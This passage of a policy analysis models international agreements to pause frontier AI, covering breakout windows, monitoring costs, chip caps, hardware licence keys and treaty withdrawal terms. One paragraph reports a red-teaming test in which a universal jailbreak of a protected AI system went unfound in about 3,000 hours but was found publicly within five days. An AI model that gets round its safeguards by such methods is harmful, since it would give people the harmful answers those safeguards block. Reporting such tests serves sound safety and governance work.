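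The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates. The window shrinks in every variation where it starts out positive, because more computing power makes a late breakout faster. The effect would be weaker for a project that had to stay entirely secret. In the model, a violator can use its country's growing stock of computing power, but if nearly all new chips went to monitored sites, a hidden project could not use them. The model fits better if a government diverts monitored chips or seizes them openly.

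Deterrence in this model also offers limited protection. At the threshold, a breakout succeeds 68% of the time because it isn't discovered soon enough. A country still doesn't gain on average by cheating, because the race that follows discovery is so much worse than the pause. But a government that feared extinction or permanent domination would be unlikely to accept those odds. Even with the most monitoring the countries could justify at the start, a breakout would succeed about half the time. Reducing that to 10% would take 0.192 findings a month, which the countries could afford only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

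The response to cheating is to restart AI development, which avoids a military strike but brings back the danger that the pause was meant to prevent. The threat to restart may also be empty. In the main example, where the probability of catastrophe in a race is 40%, the country that discovers the cheating restarts because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. If that probability were above about 53%, with everything else unchanged, it would do better to wait. The potential cheater could foresee this, and no amount of monitoring would then deter it.

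Gan tested this problem with risks from the simulation, in which a race from the start ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. Under these risks, the threat to restart the race becomes credible only in month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. The governments most convinced of the danger therefore have the least credible threat to resume the race. They may consider sabotage or air strikes, which the model leaves out.

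The model's results also depend heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that a violator wins once it passes the leader's frozen AI. In the simulation, however, a leader that restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so overtaking is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The second is that the first country to build such AI ends the danger from the other country's programme. A 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe under this assumption, but 79% if the other programme remains dangerous.

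The model also leaves out false alarms. A mistaken finding would lead one country to restart without cause, and the other would probably follow. More sensitive monitoring might produce more of these mistakes, so the best level of sensitivity could be lower than the formulas imply.

### A five-year pause and a cap on chips

Plan A would pause AI from about 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these periods. Gan gives a formula for how quickly a breakout becomes decisive when two countries have equal AI and computing power. If it would take 12 months at the start of the pause, it would take 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)) months when the pause is *d* months old. After four years, that is about one month. Deterring a breakout would then take more than 11 times as much monitoring as at the start, and the agreement would survive only if monitoring cost about 15% of the assumed amount.

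Plan A differs from this example in ways that partly offset each other. Computing power would grow 100-fold between 2033 and 2040, doubling roughly every 13 months instead of every six, so the window would shrink more slowly. But Gan's pause begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, while Plan A's would begin only when AI matches top human experts. In the model, research at that later stage is ten times as fast with the same chips. Plan A would also publish research methods, which could help a follower catch up. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so easier learning should shorten it.

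A five-year pause would therefore need either much better monitoring than the main example assumes or a way to keep the window from shrinking. In the model, the window shrinks only because the follower's research capacity grows, so the obvious way is to stop the growth of computing power. If research capacity stayed constant, a breakout in the fifth year would take as long as one in the first.

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes an optional limit on chip production that comes close to this, allowing only replacements and a modest expansion. The limit would have to apply to total computing power, since replacing old chips with an equal number of faster ones would still shorten the window. The draft's restrictions on chip research would help by slowing the development of faster chips.

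Even a perfect cap on chips would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year, which is close to the fourfold annual growth in computing power that Gan assumes. If better algorithms helped a violator as much as extra chips would, the window would still shrink about four-fifths as fast. A cap on chips therefore gains much less time without limits on research. It also gives up the economic growth that Plan A expects from a much larger supply of chips, and governments may resist that loss more than the monitoring.

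### Keys to each other's chips

A government could switch off the violator's chips instead of restarting its own programme. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a system in which each bloc of states can disable much of the other's AI computing power by refusing to renew its operating licences. They compare it to MAIM without the explosions. They expect governments to use this ability rarely, but think it would help a country that had fallen behind persuade the leading country to slow down or share its technology.

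The chips would need special hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used and can enforce rules. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the enclosure should be able to permanently disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules or steal its secret keys. Early versions may be less secure and enforce only simpler rules.

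Each government would have to trust that its rival had not built a secret weakness into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each chip two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would supervise the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. That may be enough to prevent a large secret training run, but it would not reliably stop someone from copying a model out of the system, which might take only one compromised device.

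Who can refuse a licence matters as much as the hardware. If every major power must approve each licence, any of them can stop a violator, but can also cripple a rival's economy in an unrelated dispute. To prevent such abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one major power could be enough. But a major power that violated the agreement could then license its own chips, so the keys would no longer be useful against it.

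A better compromise might be to let each side block only training. Aarne and Petrie propose always letting chips run approved models and letting small clusters run anything. Hospitals and businesses could then keep using existing AI during a dispute, and a government would have less reason to treat a refused licence as an attack. They also describe a veto limited to frontier training runs or large new deployments, but warn that this is harder to build than a simple off switch.

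The chips could also enforce a common set of rules without waiting for anyone to refuse a licence. Every major power would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version would expire after, say, three months, to keep everyone on the latest one. A majority could extend an old version, so no single government could shut down the system by refusing to sign a new one. Requiring unanimity for changes would make abuse harder, but it would also let the government least worried about AI block stricter rules.

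Fixed rules make it harder to abandon an agreement suddenly, but they are dangerous if one country secretly learns how to break the locks, because it could race ahead while refusing to sign the changes that would free the others. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable. If one side cheated, the other could respond at once, so a country would gain less by cheating first.

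They estimate that even a 10% risk of catastrophe might be enough to keep both sides in an agreement. The arithmetic is roughly as follows. Suppose a country values victory at 1.5 times the present balance of power, has a 75% chance of winning if it cheats first, and counts defeat and catastrophe as zero. Before allowing for catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, compared with 1 for complying, so a risk above 11% makes cheating the worse choice. But if victory were worth three times the present balance, the risk would have to be above 56%. Like Gan's dates, the result depends heavily on how much governments want to win.

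Keys could make Gan's agreement last longer, but only if a violator lost more than its secret project. If the other side merely stopped the project and restored the pause, the violator would be no worse off than if it had complied, so it would have no reason not to try. If the refusal instead lasted long enough to leave the violator with 0.6, the value of waiting while a rival advances, the critical window would fall from 6.89 to about 5.6 months, and the agreement would last until a little after month 24. The main benefit is that the violator's AI would stop while the other side could choose whether to resume its own.

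### How earlier treaties ended

A government that accepts such restrictions will want to know when they end. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) examines this question for a treaty in which China and the members of NATO limit the computing power used for training. He assumes that the signatories do not hold keys to each other's chips and so comply mainly to protect their reputations.

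None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets a test for deciding whether it has achieved its purpose and can end. They mainly set time limits and procedures for a country that wants to leave.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a party gave notice | Two years | Several parties violated it, at least in spirit, and Japan gave notice |
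| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left, but Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | No fixed end | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | The Soviet Union collapsed, and later treaties replaced it |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | The parties extended it once, Russia suspended its participation, and it has expired |
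| Paris Agreement (2015) | No fixed end | One year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

Many arms treaties let a country leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. In practice, each government decides for itself what counts. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. Many members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal as valid.

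A treaty could omit the right to leave, as the United Nations Charter does. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country could then normally withdraw only if all the parties consented, unless they had meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances might also release a country from the treaty. Finke gives a likely example, in which a country outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories have.

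### Deciding when the limits can be relaxed

Finke uses four criteria to judge possible conditions for relaxing the limits. A condition should reflect the real level of danger, leave governments enough control over their own policies, be easy to verify and, ideally, have worked in earlier treaties. He ranks the criteria in that order, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

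The conditions for ending an agreement that are easiest to verify are poor measures of danger. A fixed end date is clear, but the danger may not have passed by then. AI companies that expect the limits to lapse can also spend the last year preparing to race. A period without serious AI accidents would be slightly more informative, but models built under the limits may be safe even if stronger ones would not be. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident deliberately.

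Progress in safety would be the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, but experts do not agree on how to measure it. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a protected AI system to give harmful answers to ten questions. Nobody found a single method that worked on all ten. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days. If a treaty's limits had depended on the first result, they would have been relaxed too soon.

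Since nobody can yet write a good safety condition, Finke recommends imposing the limits from the start for five years while a new organisation works out when governments could relax them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first promised to do research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

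The weakness of this plan is that if talks fail, a government that wants to race can end the halt just by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite default, with no end date and limits that stay until both the United States and China agree to relax them. A government that benefits from the halt can therefore keep it in place after the danger has passed. The better default depends on which mistake would be worse. If AI might cause extinction, ending the halt too early is the greater danger, but permanent limits give whoever enforces them more time to abuse their power.

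Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt, though they leave the details open:

- Alignment researchers have solved relevant problems successfully for years, and there is an established consensus that their methods work for ASI.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A cautious international project, under global monitoring, carries out further development.

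Governments could add conditions on unemployment, the concentration of power or international stability. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. Members would hold a review conference every three years.

The alignment condition would be hard to satisfy during a halt. Researchers could build a long record of success with existing models and small new ones, but the same methods might fail on a superintelligence. Researchers could not test these methods on much stronger models without first relaxing the limits. Finke's idea of raising the limit in stages could help, because each stage would provide evidence for the next. However, each stage would also bring AI closer to the level that governments fear.

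Finke warns that if the treaty requires a particular country to join the international project before the limits can end, that country can keep the limits in force by staying out. A successful project could also become more powerful than any of its members, so governments may not want to create it.

### How much notice a departing country should give

Finke would let a country leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He imagines an outside country that obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one company has completed a frontier facility in about four. To stay ahead, the signatories should therefore be free to resume development within four months. This notice period would be fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 international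 agreements in one study required at least four months.

The calculation works only if the treaty's limit is high enough that reaching it requires a very large new data centre. Under the much lower limit that Scher and colleagues propose, an outside country could use a modest cluster in an existing building, and four months might be too long. If the signatories could prevent outsiders from obtaining the chips, they would not need the withdrawal clause. Finke would leave it out if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

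Scher and colleagues require a year's notice, much longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they concede that they found no clear precedent for also making a departing country give up its chip clusters. Their clause protects the remaining members from the country that leaves, whereas Finke's protects members from an outsider that is catching up. Under the stricter rule, a country would have almost no reason to leave in order to race, but one alarmed by an outsider would have to give up its chips before it could respond. It would have a strong incentive to keep them and break the agreement instead.

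Neither notice period would do much against a government that planned to cheat. Giving notice draws closer scrutiny, so a government preparing a breakout would do better to stay in the agreement and hide its work for as long as possible. The notice period mainly helps when a government leaves honestly, because it gives the other members time to negotiate before the limits stop applying.
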